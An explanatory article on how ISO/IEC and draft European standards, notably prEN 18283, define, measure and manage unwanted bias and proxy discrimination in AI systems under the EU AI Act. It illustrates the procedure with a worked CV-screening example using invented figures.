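# Standards for measuring and monitoring unwanted bias and proxy discrimination in AI systems

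## What AI bias standards are and how they gain legal force

AI bias standards are technical documents that set out how the maker or user of an AI system should look for, measure and reduce unfair differences between groups of people. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write standards for worldwide use, while the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrotechnical sister body, CENELEC, write them for Europe. Following the standards is voluntary, but under the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, some European standards can give companies that follow them a legal advantage.

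### Bias and discrimination in a hiring tool

*How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (Mittelstadt, 2024), a guide for national equality bodies, describes a tool that screens CVs to help an employer decide whom to interview. The tool has learned that career breaks and short-term contracts are associated with poor job performance, so it marks down applicants who have them. Some of those breaks were maternity or paternity leave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of female applicants and 10% of male applicants have a career break, and that the tool rejects everyone with a break and passes half of the rest. Then 35% of the women and 45% of the men pass, even though applicants' sex is not an input to the tool.

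In the broad technical sense, bias is any systematic difference in how a system treats people or things. A tool for filling a nursing job that ranks applicants with a nursing licence above those without one is biased in this sense, and would be useless if it were not. Unwanted bias is a systematic difference that the system's makers, its users or the law do not accept. The law forbids discrimination based on protected characteristics, such as sex, ethnic origin, disability and age.

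If the developer had told the tool to deduct points from women, the employer who relied on it would be discriminating directly, which means treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic. A penalty on career breaks looks neutral, but it is indirect discrimination if it puts women at a particular disadvantage and the employer cannot justify it. US lawyers call roughly the same kind of discrimination "disparate impact". To justify the penalty under the EU's equality directives, the employer must show that it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. The ten-point gap in the example is evidence of the disadvantage, but whether the employer can justify the penalty depends on what the job needs and what else the employer could have done.

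The line between the two kinds of discrimination is less clear than the definitions suggest. Under EU law, treating a woman worse because of pregnancy or maternity leave is itself sex discrimination. An employer would therefore face far greater legal risk from a tool that recognised maternity leave and penalised it specifically than from one that penalised all career breaks alike. In the second tool, the career break is a proxy, meaning a feature that stands in for a protected characteristic because it carries information about that characteristic. Lawyers and computer scientists disagree about the exact definition of a proxy.

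### How ISO and IEC define bias

The two ISO/IEC documents most directly about bias use the word differently. The older one, *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (TR 24027, 2021), defines bias, in the passage that Mittelstadt quotes, as a "systematic difference in treatment" of certain objects, people or groups compared with others. This neutral definition covers both the nursing licence and the career break. The document's introduction separates "desired bias", which a system needs to meet its objectives, from unwanted bias, which is "not intended in the objectives".

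Three years later ISO/IEC (2024) published TS 12791, which has "unwanted bias" in its title but defines neither "bias" nor "unwanted bias" in its list of terms. The definition of "bias" is in a separate vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989:2022, which repeats the 2021 wording almost exactly. TS 12791 does define data bias, as properties of data that, if unaddressed, lead to systems that "perform better or worse" for different objects, people or groups. It also defines the at-risk group as the people whom unwanted bias can harm.

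One definition concerns how a system treats different groups and the other how well it performs for them, and a system can differ in one respect without differing in the other. The CV tool might predict job performance equally well for men and women but still invite fewer women, in which case only its treatment differs. Or it might invite equal shares of men and women but be wrong about the women far more often. A standard that covered only treatment or only performance would miss one of these problems.

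Defining unwanted bias by what the system's objectives intend has a weakness, because an employer may intend to penalise career breaks, and the 2021 wording would arguably make that bias a desired one. The European draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, has the same problem. According to the project notice *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), from the German standards institute DIN, the standard's scope includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". (The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service; the deployer uses it.) Mittelstadt takes this wording to mean that companies decide case by case which biases they want, and expects the European standards to leave that decision with them.

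However, the scope statement also places all this "in the context of the AI Act", which requires providers to look for biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The better reading of the scope therefore seems to be that a company cannot make such a bias acceptable by writing it into a specification, though the scope does not say so explicitly.

### Reports, specifications and standards

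The letters before a document's number show what type of document it is, which determines whether a company can comply with it. "TR" marks a technical report, which surveys the state of the art. A technical report contains no requirements or recommendations, as Mittelstadt explains, so a company cannot comply with one. TR 24027 lists sources of bias, including the prejudices of people who label data and unrepresentative samples. It also describes several bias measures, which are numbers used to compare a system's results between groups.

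A technical specification (TS) can contain requirements. Standards bodies use this form when experts have not yet reached full consensus or when the subject is still developing. Drafters mark a requirement with "shall" and a recommendation with "should", and the final draft of TS 12791, ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), contains both. Before evaluating a system, an organisation "shall determine appropriate tolerances for functional correctness", meaning how much error it will accept. If correctness differs between groups, it must tell the stakeholders concerned and explain the difference. The draft sets no figure for the tolerance, so the organisation chooses one and justifies it in writing. The specification covers only systems that sort cases into classes (classification) or predict a number (regression), so it applies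 to a CV scorer but not to a chatbot that writes interview questions.

A full standard can also contain requirements, and it rests on a wider consensus. European standards carry the letters "EN", preceded by "pr" while in draft. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, insist that technical reports and technical specifications are not standards, a distinction that matters a good deal in law. A "shall" in TS 12791 binds only an organisation that chooses to claim conformity or has promised it in a contract. CEN and CENELEC have adopted both documents, the report as CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023), but they remain a technical report and a technical specification, so TS 12791 is no more binding than before.

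The document with legal effect is the harmonised standard, a European standard that CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request and the Commission then cites in the EU's Official Journal.

### From an article of the AI Act to a presumption of conformity

The route starts with a requirement in the Act, and for bias the main one is Article 10, which covers data for high-risk systems. These are AI systems in uses, such as hiring or credit, where the Act places its strictest requirements on permitted systems. Providers must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or "lead to discrimination prohibited under Union law", and must take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. Article 15 also covers biases that emerge once a system is in use. Mittelstadt points out that the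 Act does not define bias or give providers guidance on how to comply with non-discrimination law. EU product law commonly leaves such details to technical standards.

The European Commission then requests the standards from CEN and CENELEC. It sent its first request in May 2023 and replaced it with the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). Both requests cover ten areas, including risk management, dataset governance and quality, accuracy, and quality management.

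CEN and CENELEC draft the standards through a joint committee, JTC 21. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, lists 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in development as of July 2026. JTC 21 may start from ISO and IEC texts, but under the 2025 request it may base a harmonised standard on them only if they are compatible with the purpose and approach of the Act. This is an obstacle for bias standards because ISO and IEC, unlike the European bodies, do not have to address risks to fundamental rights. According to Mittelstadt, participation in standards work is also uneven, with manufacturers playing the central role and civil society groups, short of money and staff, mostly attending as observers. The Commission now requires CEN and CENELEC to report on how they have secured effective participation by small firms and societal stakeholders.

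The Commission may see a draft standard before it goes out for public comment. For example, JTC 21 sent its draft on risk management to the Commission before the public enquiry, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026).

During the public enquiry, the participating countries vote on the draft and send comments. The enquiry on the quality management draft ran for twelve weeks, from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. Seventeen organisations with partner or liaison status in JTC 21 could also comment. The working group must then resolve the comments before CEN and CENELEC can adopt and publish the final text.

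Before a published standard can gain legal effect, the Commission assesses whether it meets the Commission's request and satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover. For this assessment, every harmonised standard must include an "Annex Z", which matches its clauses to the articles of the Act and lists whatever the standard leaves out. Definitions are checked separately. The Act's own definitions prevail, but drafters may define terms that the Act does not, such as bias, provided they do not contradict the legislators' intent. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal.

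From then on, a system that conforms to the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means it is legally taken to meet the requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *Understanding standardisation AI Act*, this in practice shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which have to disprove conformity. A provider may still ignore the standard and show compliance in another way, but it then bears the extra work and risk.

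The presumption applies only to the articles, or parts of articles, that the standard covers. If a standard covered only part of Article 10, the provider would still have to prove compliance with the rest. The presumption also applies only under the AI Act, not under equality law. Even if the CV tool satisfied every clause of a cited bias standard, a rejected applicant could still sue the employer for indirect discrimination, and the court would decide the case under the equality directives and the national laws that implement them.

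Access to standards is also contentious, because standards bodies usually sell their texts. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in the disclosure of harmonised standards, and the Commission noted in its 2025 request that people may apply for access to the AI standards on that basis.

### What the Commission asked for on proxies

The European Commission has changed its wording on bias twice. Its *Draft Standardisation Request* (2022) asked for data governance procedures that included "detecting and addressing biases or any other relevant shortcomings in data". The request it adopted in May 2023, which Davis and Schmidt quote, added "and potential for proxy discrimination" after "biases". Proxy discrimination is disadvantage produced through a proxy, like the career break in the CV tool. CEN and CENELEC had an explicit instruction to deal with it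 for two years.

The Commission's 2025 standardisation request, which repealed the earlier one, asks only that the standards on data "comprehensively cover all elements referred to in Article 10" of the AI Act. That part of the request names neither proxies nor bias. The Commission gave a general reason for the change, which was that the request should reflect the final text of the Act, adopted since the earlier request. Nothing in the decision suggests that the Commission wanted to leave proxies out.

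Proxy discrimination is probably still covered, because a proxy can produce indirect discrimination, EU law prohibits indirect discrimination, and Article 10 requires providers to look for biases likely to lead to prohibited discrimination. But a critic who finds no proxy test in a draft standard can no longer quote a line in the request, and has to show that the draft fails to cover Article 10 without such a test.

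### Where the documents stand in December 2026

Two American documents often appear alongside the European and international ones. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, issued IEEE 7003-2024, a voluntary standard on algorithmic bias. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published Special Publication 1270 in 2022 as guidance. Following either document cannot lead to a presumption of conformity in the EU.

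| Document | Kind | Purpose | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24027:2021 | Technical report | Surveys sources of bias, ways to measure it and ways to treat it | Published; adopted in Europe in 2023 |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791:2024 | Technical specification | Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression | Published; adopted in Europe in 2024 |
| IEEE 7003-2024 | Standard of a professional association | Process for addressing bias when creating an algorithmic system | Published |
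| NIST SP 1270 | US government guidance | Identifying and managing bias in AI | Published in 2022 |
| prEN 18283 | Draft European standard | Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias | Public enquiry opened in October 2026; not cited |
| prEN 18284 | Draft European standard | Quality and governance of datasets | In development; not cited |
| EN 18286:2026 | European standard | Quality management system for AI Act purposes | Published in July 2026; cited in October 2026 |

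EN 18286 is the only one of the seven with legal force under the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first standard published in support of the Act, and it was the first the Commission cited. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) explains that it concerns the provider's internal organisation under Article 17. It therefore gives no presumption of conformity regarding biased data, and providers do not yet have a cited standard to rely on for the bias duties of Article 10.

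EN 18286 gives some idea of how long the bias draft, prEN 18283, may take. Its enquiry opened on 30 October 2025. CEN and CENELEC adopted the text on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The process took a little under a year from enquiry to citation. At the same pace, prEN 18283 would reach the Official Journal in about October 2027, though it is more likely to come later than earlier because bias is a more contentious subject than quality management. This schedule would also overrun the Commission's request, which, as adopted in 2025, expires on 28 February 2027.

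CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. That autumn, their governing technical board paused new projects unrelated to the Commission's request and adopted exceptional measures to speed up the rest, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025). The delay was one reason the European Parliament and Council moved the Act's own dates in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026.

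Under the amended timetable, the rules for high-risk systems take effect in two stages, according to the European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). They apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in the regulated products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices. The provider of the CV tool therefore has until December 2027. If prEN 18283 keeps to the pace of EN 18286, that provider will have roughly two months between the citation of the bias standard and the day its duties begin.

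## How the draft European standard turns a fairness choice into a test

The provider of the CV tool can already see what the bias standard is likely to require, because DIN sells an English edition of the public-enquiry draft of prEN 18283, dated November 2026. Napolitano (2026) described the draft's procedure in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*. She criticizes the AI Act's approach, but her account of the steps is purely descriptive.

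According to Napolitano, the provider first identifies the groups of people at risk. Before testing, it also chooses and justifies a bias measure for each risk and sets its tolerances, the largest differences between groups that it will accept. The draft requires the provider to test the data and the system's outputs, but only recommends testing the real-world effects on people. The provider records its choices in a bias profile, which becomes part of the technical documentation that the AI Act requires for every high-risk system. The draft acknowledges that no system can do best on every bias measure at once, and it leaves the choice of measures to the provider.

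### How the draft took shape

Work on the standard began in November 2024. James Davenport of the University of Bath, who convenes the JTC 21 working group writing it, listed its main clauses as of June 2025 in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025). Clause 6 covered how bias appears in AI systems and datasets, and clause 7 gave examples. Clause 8 set requirements for managing bias, clause 9 dealt with assessing it, clause 10 with reducing it and clause 11 with reducing its impact. Davenport had written "help welcomed" next to the sub-clause on bias measures.

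Every other sub-clause on his list concerned datasets or the labels people attach to data. None of the headings mentioned groups at risk, tolerances or a system's outputs. The text under the headings may have covered these, but the drafters seem to have started from the data rules in Article 10 and only later given equal weight to how the finished system behaves.

The working group spent three days in Delft in January 2026 on the draft and its companion on dataset quality, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). It aimed to send both to the Commission by 15 June. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that the group circulated a working draft in March for five weeks of comments, and that the trade unions proposed extra guidance on mitigating bias.

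### Choosing the groups

The provider starts from the categories in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which prohibits discrimination on grounds "such as" sex, age, disability, sexual orientation, race, colour, ethnic or social origin, membership of a national minority, language, religion or belief, political or other opinion, genetic features, property and birth. The article's second paragraph adds nationality, within limits.

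The Charter's list is much longer than the one in the EU's equality directives, which cover sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. A CV tool that marked down applicants from poor districts would raise a question of discrimination based on social origin under the Charter. It would breach the directives only if it also disadvantaged a group they protect, such as an ethnic minority concentrated in those districts. The Charter introduces its list with "such as", so a provider cannot treat even that list as complete.

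The provider still has to turn these characteristics into groups it can compare. For age, it must decide where "older" begins. Cut-offs at 50 and 60 can give different results from the same test, so a provider that chose between them after seeing the scores could report the smaller gap. The provider must also decide which characteristics matter for the system. Political opinion has little bearing on a tool that reads X-rays, but it may matter for one that screens CVs, which can mention work for a party or a trade union.

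Groups can also overlap. The CV tool rejects everyone with a career break and passes half of the other applicants. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply, and 200 of each are over 50. Half of the women over 50 have had a career break, compared with a quarter of the younger women and a tenth of the men of any age. The tool then passes 35% of all women and 45% of all men, as before. It passes 35% of applicants over 50 and about 41% of younger ones. But it passes only 25% of women over 50, compared with 45% of men over 50. A provider that accepted gaps of up to ten points and tested sex and age separately would approve this tool, although the pass rate for women over 50 is twenty points lower than for men of the same age.

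Article 21 names characteristics one at a time, so it does not by itself lead a provider to test how a system treats older women. Case law gives providers little reason to do so either. In *Parris v Trinity College Dublin* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice considered a pension scheme that paid a survivor's pension only if the member had married or entered a civil partnership before turning 60. Ireland had no civil partnerships until 2011, so the rule excluded gay members born before 1951. The Court held that a rule cannot discriminate on the combination of age and sexual orientation if it does not discriminate on either alone. The EU's 2023 directive on pay transparency does recognise discrimination on a combination of sex and another protected ground, but it covers only pay.

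A provider cannot test every combination. Six characteristics with two groups each make 64 combinations, and a test set of 1,000 CVs would include about 16 people for each, even if applicants were spread evenly across them. The provider therefore needs a reason to pick some combinations over others. For the CV tool, the provider would pick older women because they are more likely than other applicants to have taken a career break.

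### Choosing the measure and the tolerance

Napolitano illustrates the choice of a bias measure with applicants who wear blue or red shoes. Each group has 100 applicants, and 50 of the blue group and 20 of the red group are qualified. A tool that recommends the same share of each group might put forward 30 from each. A tool that recommends the same share of the qualified people in each group, say 80%, would put forward 40 from the blue group and 16 from the red group.

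Each tool is fair by its own measure, but the first recommends almost twice as many people in the red group, including at least ten who do not count as qualified. An employer that trusts its record of who is qualified would prefer the second tool. If the record reflects past discrimination, for example because managers gave red-shoe employees worse ratings than they deserved, the employer has a reason to prefer the first. Under the draft, the provider makes and justifies this choice separately for each risk, so one system can have several fairness measures.

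The provider must then set its tolerances before it tests. Otherwise, a provider that had already found a nine-point gap could look for reasons to accept ten. Annex IV of the AI Act requires dated and signed test reports in the technical documentation, so if the bias profile is also dated, an inspector can check that the tolerance came first. But the dates would not reveal any informal tests the provider ran before the official one.

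The draft also requires the provider to show that the system is acceptable. If the test data contain too few disabled applicants to tell whether the CV tool treats them fairly, the tool does not pass. If systems were instead presumed acceptable until shown otherwise, the same lack of evidence would count in the provider's favour.

### Data, outputs and real-world outcomes

For the CV tool, the data are past applications and the performance ratings of the people hired. The outputs are the tool's decisions to pass or reject, and the outcomes are interviews and jobs. Acceptable outputs can still lead to unequal outcomes. Suppose the tool ranked applicants instead, and recruiters read only the first twenty CVs. A small difference in average score between men and women could then leave very few women among those twenty.

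The draft recommends outcome tests but doesn't require them, possibly because the employer, rather than the provider, knows who got the job. This is still a serious gap, because a claim of indirect discrimination depends on the disadvantage people suffer, and a provider could complete every mandatory test without learning how many women its customers interview.

### A bias profile for the CV tool

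A short bias profile for the tool might look like the table below. The figures are invented and follow from the example of the 2,000 applicants.

| Groups compared | Risk | Bias measure and reason | Tolerance | Result of output test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women lose interviews because of maternity and care breaks | Difference in share passed, because past performance ratings may be biased | 5 points | 35% and 45%: outside tolerance |
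| Applicants over 50 and younger applicants | Longer careers leave more time for breaks | Difference in share passed, for the same reason | 5 points | 35% and 41%: outside tolerance |
| Women over 50 and men over 50 | Age and care breaks combine | Difference in share passed, for the same reason | 5 points | 25% and 45%: outside tolerance |
| Disabled and other applicants | The tool misses qualified people whose illness left gaps in their CVs | Difference in share of qualified applicants passed, because a separate skills test shows who is qualified | 5 points | Too few disabled applicants to tell: not shown to be acceptable |

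The profile would also record any outcome tests that employers had agreed to and the data tests, such as a check on whether the training data include enough women over 50. Because the tool fails all four comparisons, Article 10 would require the provider to take appropriate measures. The provider might stop the tool from using career breaks, collect more test data on disabled applicants and then test again.

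The results depend heavily on the tolerance. At ten points, the first two comparisons would pass and only the one for women over 50 would clearly fail. At twenty points, that one would pass too. The provider therefore has to explain why it chose five. It might argue from the number of people affected. With 1,000 female applicants, a five-point gap means 50 fewer women reach the next stage than would at the men's rate.

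### Comparison with IEEE 7003-2024 and TS 12791

IEEE 7003-2024 also uses the term "bias profile", for a running record of how an organisation has dealt with bias over the life of a system, including its decisions about stakeholders, data, risks and mitigation. New staff and outside reviewers can use it to trace the reasons for the team's decisions. The European profile serves this purpose too, but it also contains limits that the provider has fixed in advance, and it is part of the documentation that public authorities can demand. A company that already keeps an IEEE profile would have much of the material for the European one, but it might still have to add tolerances and check its list of groups against the Charter.

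ISO/IEC TS 12791 follows the life cycle of a system. At the first stage, inception, an organisation identifies stakeholders, defines their needs and requirements, considers procurement and data sources, connects the work to risk management and sets acceptance criteria. It therefore sets these criteria before design and development begin, which is even earlier than in prEN 18283.

The two documents also set out different ways to identify the people at risk. An organisation that starts with stakeholders, as in TS 12791, may overlook a group that no one represents in the project. One that starts with the Charter is less likely to miss such a group if the law protects it, but may miss people who fit no legal category, such as applicants who changed careers. Using both methods would take little work, since each produces only a list of groups to consider.

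### Should the provider choose?

Napolitano's main objection is that providers will make these choices out of public view. The AI Act and EU data protection law give people some rights to an explanation of automated decisions, but people have no right to learn in advance which kind of fairness a provider chose, what biases it found or how large a difference it accepted. Only the provider and the authorities see the bias profile, so she argues that people cannot contest these choices.

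Her main example is Facebook's delivery of job advertisements. The campaign group Global Witness placed advertisements that did not target either sex. In France, women made up 93% of the people shown the advertisement for preschool teachers and 6% of those shown the one for mechanics. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found the system discriminatory in February 2025, and France's equality regulator did so that October. Facebook's owner, Meta, rejected the French ruling, arguing that it simply uses algorithms to try to reach the people most interested in an advertisement, much as a sports brand advertises in a sports magazine.

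Annex III of the AI Act lists targeted job advertising as a high-risk use. Under the draft standard, a company in Meta's position would probably have to write down such an argument before testing, along with a bias measure and a tolerance. That would be an improvement, because an authority could ask why the company considered so large a gap acceptable. But the authority would first need a reason to look, and in Meta's case it came from an outside investigation.

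The argument for letting providers choose is that no single limit suits every system. A five-point gap in the share of CVs passed has different consequences from a five-point gap in the share of tumours missed. Davis and Schmidt warn that a European standard could be too vague to guide anyone or too prescriptive for the variety of AI systems and social values. This is a good argument against one limit for all systems, but a weaker one against separate limits for separate uses, such as CV screening and credit scoring. Davis and Schmidt do expect, however, that guidance for so many settings would take a great deal of drafting.

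Defenders of the draft can also point out that a written justification can be challenged. Market surveillance authorities can demand the technical documentation, and the Act lets equality bodies request it when they need it for their work. A provider that had set a twenty-point tolerance for the CV tool would have to defend that figure. But unless the standard sets criteria for a good reason, an inspector can confirm that the provider gave a reason but will struggle to reject it.

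In February 2026 the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, how it assesses harmonised standards. Under its checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and allow objective verification of compliance. Suppose two providers sold identical CV-screening tools but set tolerances of five and fifteen points. The same ten-point gap would fail one tool and pass the other. That is hard to reconcile with the checklist, so the drafters may have to limit what counts as a justification for a tolerance.

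### Do standards bodies have the standing to decide?

Some critics object to the committee's role rather than the provider's. Goodman (2023) argues in *Thinking Outside the Technical Standardisation Box* that the AI Act raises "hard normative questions" that standards bodies are unlikely to answer. He takes the phrase from Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt and applies it to trade-offs between competing interests and to disputed concepts, such as what makes a dataset "sufficiently representative". Goodman accepts that leaving technical details to standards bodies has worked for toys and explosives, where the main danger is physical injury. But this approach depends on legislators first making the political choices and stating them precisely, and the AI Act sets no limit on how large a difference between groups can be.

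Before the AI Act, the EU had never used harmonised standards to show compliance with fundamental rights, according to *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, considered the task more than technical. In a September 2025 letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she wrote that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about the right level of protection.

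According to Davis and Schmidt, standards bodies therefore face a dilemma. They can settle such questions themselves, for which they arguably lack legitimacy, or seek agreement among stakeholders whose interests diverge, which may be impossible. prEN 18283 largely avoids the dilemma by prescribing a procedure and leaving the provider to choose the measure and the limit. But a provider has even less standing than a standards committee to decide how much inequality a society should accept, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. If the committee set the limits instead, Napolitano's objection would be much weaker but Goodman's would be somewhat stronger, and only a public body could meet both.

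*For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, proposes barring the EU from using standards to define ethical values or fundamental rights. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, suggested that the Commission write "common specifications" on rights, and that a benchmarking institute take up questions that JTC 21 avoids or answers badly. Goodman preferred regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop systems under a regulator's supervision and workable conventions emerge from the cases. The Commission said in February 2026 that it had no plans for common specifications under the AI Act, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

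The Commission can reply that it is already involved. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards for the Act. They found problems with the drafts' level of detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together. Davis and Schmidt note that the Commission has also told CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise in fundamental rights. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, and after citation the European Parliament or a member state can lodge a formal objection.

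These controls constrain the final text but give the Commission limited influence over the value choices in it. The Commission's observers do not vote or draft text, and the Commission says it is not allowed to interfere with technical content that meets the legal requirements. The Act's requirements on bias are so general that many procedures could meet them.

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights could supply more of the missing expertise. According to ETUC, the agency and the consumer group ANEC held a webinar in February 2026 on the agency's report about the risks of high-risk AI, which draws on interviews with providers and deployers. Drafters can use that report, but the agency is not among the JTC 21 participants the Commission named to the Ombudsman.

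### Who takes part, and what the public can see

In *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined the membership of JTC 21. Of the 143 members, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55% (Euronews, 2025). Civil society accounted for 9%. Microsoft and IBM had four members each.

The Commission gave the Ombudsman a different picture, citing a JTC 21 survey in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The two counts may differ mainly in how they classify people. The survey's majority combines four categories, and the campaigners may have counted some of its independents as consultants. The survey was also voluntary, and ETUC cautions that the 146 of 195 eligible participants who answered may not be representative. Neither count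 measures how much influence anyone has over the text.

The Commission considers it reasonable for industry to have a large role, because the work needs technical knowledge and companies are the main users of standards. It also funds some of the opposition, giving ANEC €1.37 million and ETUC €366,000 a year on average for their work on standards of all kinds. ANEC has experts in every JTC 21 working group, and Equinet, the network of equality bodies, also takes part.

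Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. CEN and CENELEC share working documents only with the bodies that cooperate on the standards, and their code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about one another's identity and affiliation. The Commission says it does not know the experts' affiliations either, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each person.

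Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted CEN and CENELEC to publish experts' affiliations, consultants' clients, minutes and working documents, under rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission replied that those rules require experts to have no conflict of interest, which would exclude the companies that build AI systems. It also said that the public has no overriding interest in the documents behind a draft standard, because the draft is not yet part of EU law. Disclosure, it added, would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.

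The first part of that reply addresses only one of the complainant's demands, because a committee can admit people with commercial interests and still publish who employs them. The law is also less settled than the Commission suggested. In April 2026, the European Ombudsman pointed out in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the Court of Justice's 2024 ruling on access to finished harmonised standards did not settle whether the public may also see agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

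The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. According to the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of their work. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Her office published that request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). She cannot compel the Commission to act on it and has no authority over CEN and CENELEC.

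For now, the public enquiry is the main way for outsiders to influence prEN 18283. Anyone in a country that belongs to CEN and CENELEC may comment, including people outside the national standards body, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). An enquiry can change a draft. The quality management draft drew 1,288 comments and failed its first vote, so the working group had to revise it before adoption. Critics can use the current enquiry to propose that providers publish a summary of the bias profile, or that the standard set a maximum tolerance for CV screening.

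## What standards require of training and test data

The data tests in prEN 18283 support compliance with Article 10 of the AI Act, which covers training, validation and testing data. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, includes the definitions of all three. Developers use training data to fit the parameters a system learns. They use validation data to tune the settings it does not learn and to check that it has not simply memorised its examples. Testing data provide an independent evaluation of the system before it goes on the market.

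The provider of the CV tool might train it on the CVs and performance ratings of past recruits and test it on the CVs of 2,000 later applicants. If a system is not trained, such as a set of hand-written rules, the quality criteria apply only to its testing data.

### The standards on data quality

The main European document on data will be prEN 18284. According to StandICT.eu's *Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, it defines metrics and a method for assessing whether datasets are representative, relevant, complete and correct. Article 10(3) requires these qualities. Work on the draft began in September 2024, according to DIN's *Quality and governance of datasets in AI*.

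According to the outline that Davenport presented in June 2025, prEN 18284 covers a dataset from planning through collection, labelling and release to retirement. For removing bias from raw data or labels, it refers the reader to prEN 18283, so a provider will need both. The last clause of prEN 18284 covers the use of datasets, especially the "semantic independence" of testing data. The phrase probably means that test cases should not be near copies of training cases. If someone applied twice with a lightly reworded CV, and one version went into each set, the test would partly measure how well the tool had memorised its training data.

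The international series on data quality, ISO/IEC 5259, is further along. CEN-CENELEC's *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* (TR 18115, 2024) describes its five parts. Part 1 sets out the terminology and part 2 the measures of data quality. Part 3 contains requirements for managing data quality but prescribes no metrics. Part 4 describes a process for acquiring, preparing and labelling data, and part 5 explains how an organisation's governing body should oversee this work. European enquiries on parts 3 and 4 ran from 31 January to 3 April 2025, according to CEN's *Data quality management requirements and guidelines* (2025) and *Data quality process framework* (2025).

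TR 18115 is a technical report that adds only an overview and a common vocabulary, but it usefully distinguishes the qualities of individual records (completeness and accuracy) from those of a whole dataset (representativeness, balance and avoidance of bias). For example, every CV in a dataset can be accurate even if the dataset contains almost no women over 50.

The ISO/IEC 5259 series defines data quality by whether data meet the organisation's own requirements, according to the definition repeated in ISO/IEC TS 12791. This weakness resembles the problem with "unwanted bias". A company that never required data on disabled applicants could meet the definition with data that include none. Under Article 10(3), data must suit the system's intended purpose and the people on whom deployers will use it. A provider that relies on ISO/IEC 5259 therefore first has to include the requirements of Article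 10 in its own data requirements.

### What Article 10 requires

Article 10(2) lists what a provider's data governance must cover, beginning with design choices. For the CV tool, the most important choice is what to predict. The provider must also state its assumptions about what the data measure, for example that a manager's rating measures job performance. Once that assumption is written down, someone can ask whether it holds equally well for staff who took parental leave.

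The provider must record where the data came from and, for personal data, why they were originally collected. That purpose can explain a bias. If managers gave the ratings to share out a fixed bonus budget, for example, they may have marked down people who were on leave for half the year. Labelling, cleaning and other preparation need the same attention. Deleting everyone with less than twelve months' continuous service could remove more women than men.

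The provider then assesses whether it has enough suitable data, examines the data for bias, and takes measures against any bias it finds. It must also identify gaps that prevent compliance and work out how to fill them. In the bias profile for the CV tool, the shortage of disabled applicants is one such gap, so the provider would have to say how it plans to find more.

Article 10(3) requires data to be relevant, but only "sufficiently" representative, and free of errors and complete only "to the best extent possible". The data must also have appropriate statistical properties, including for the groups of people on whom deployers will use the system. A provider may meet these requirements with a combination of datasets, which helps when one group is small.

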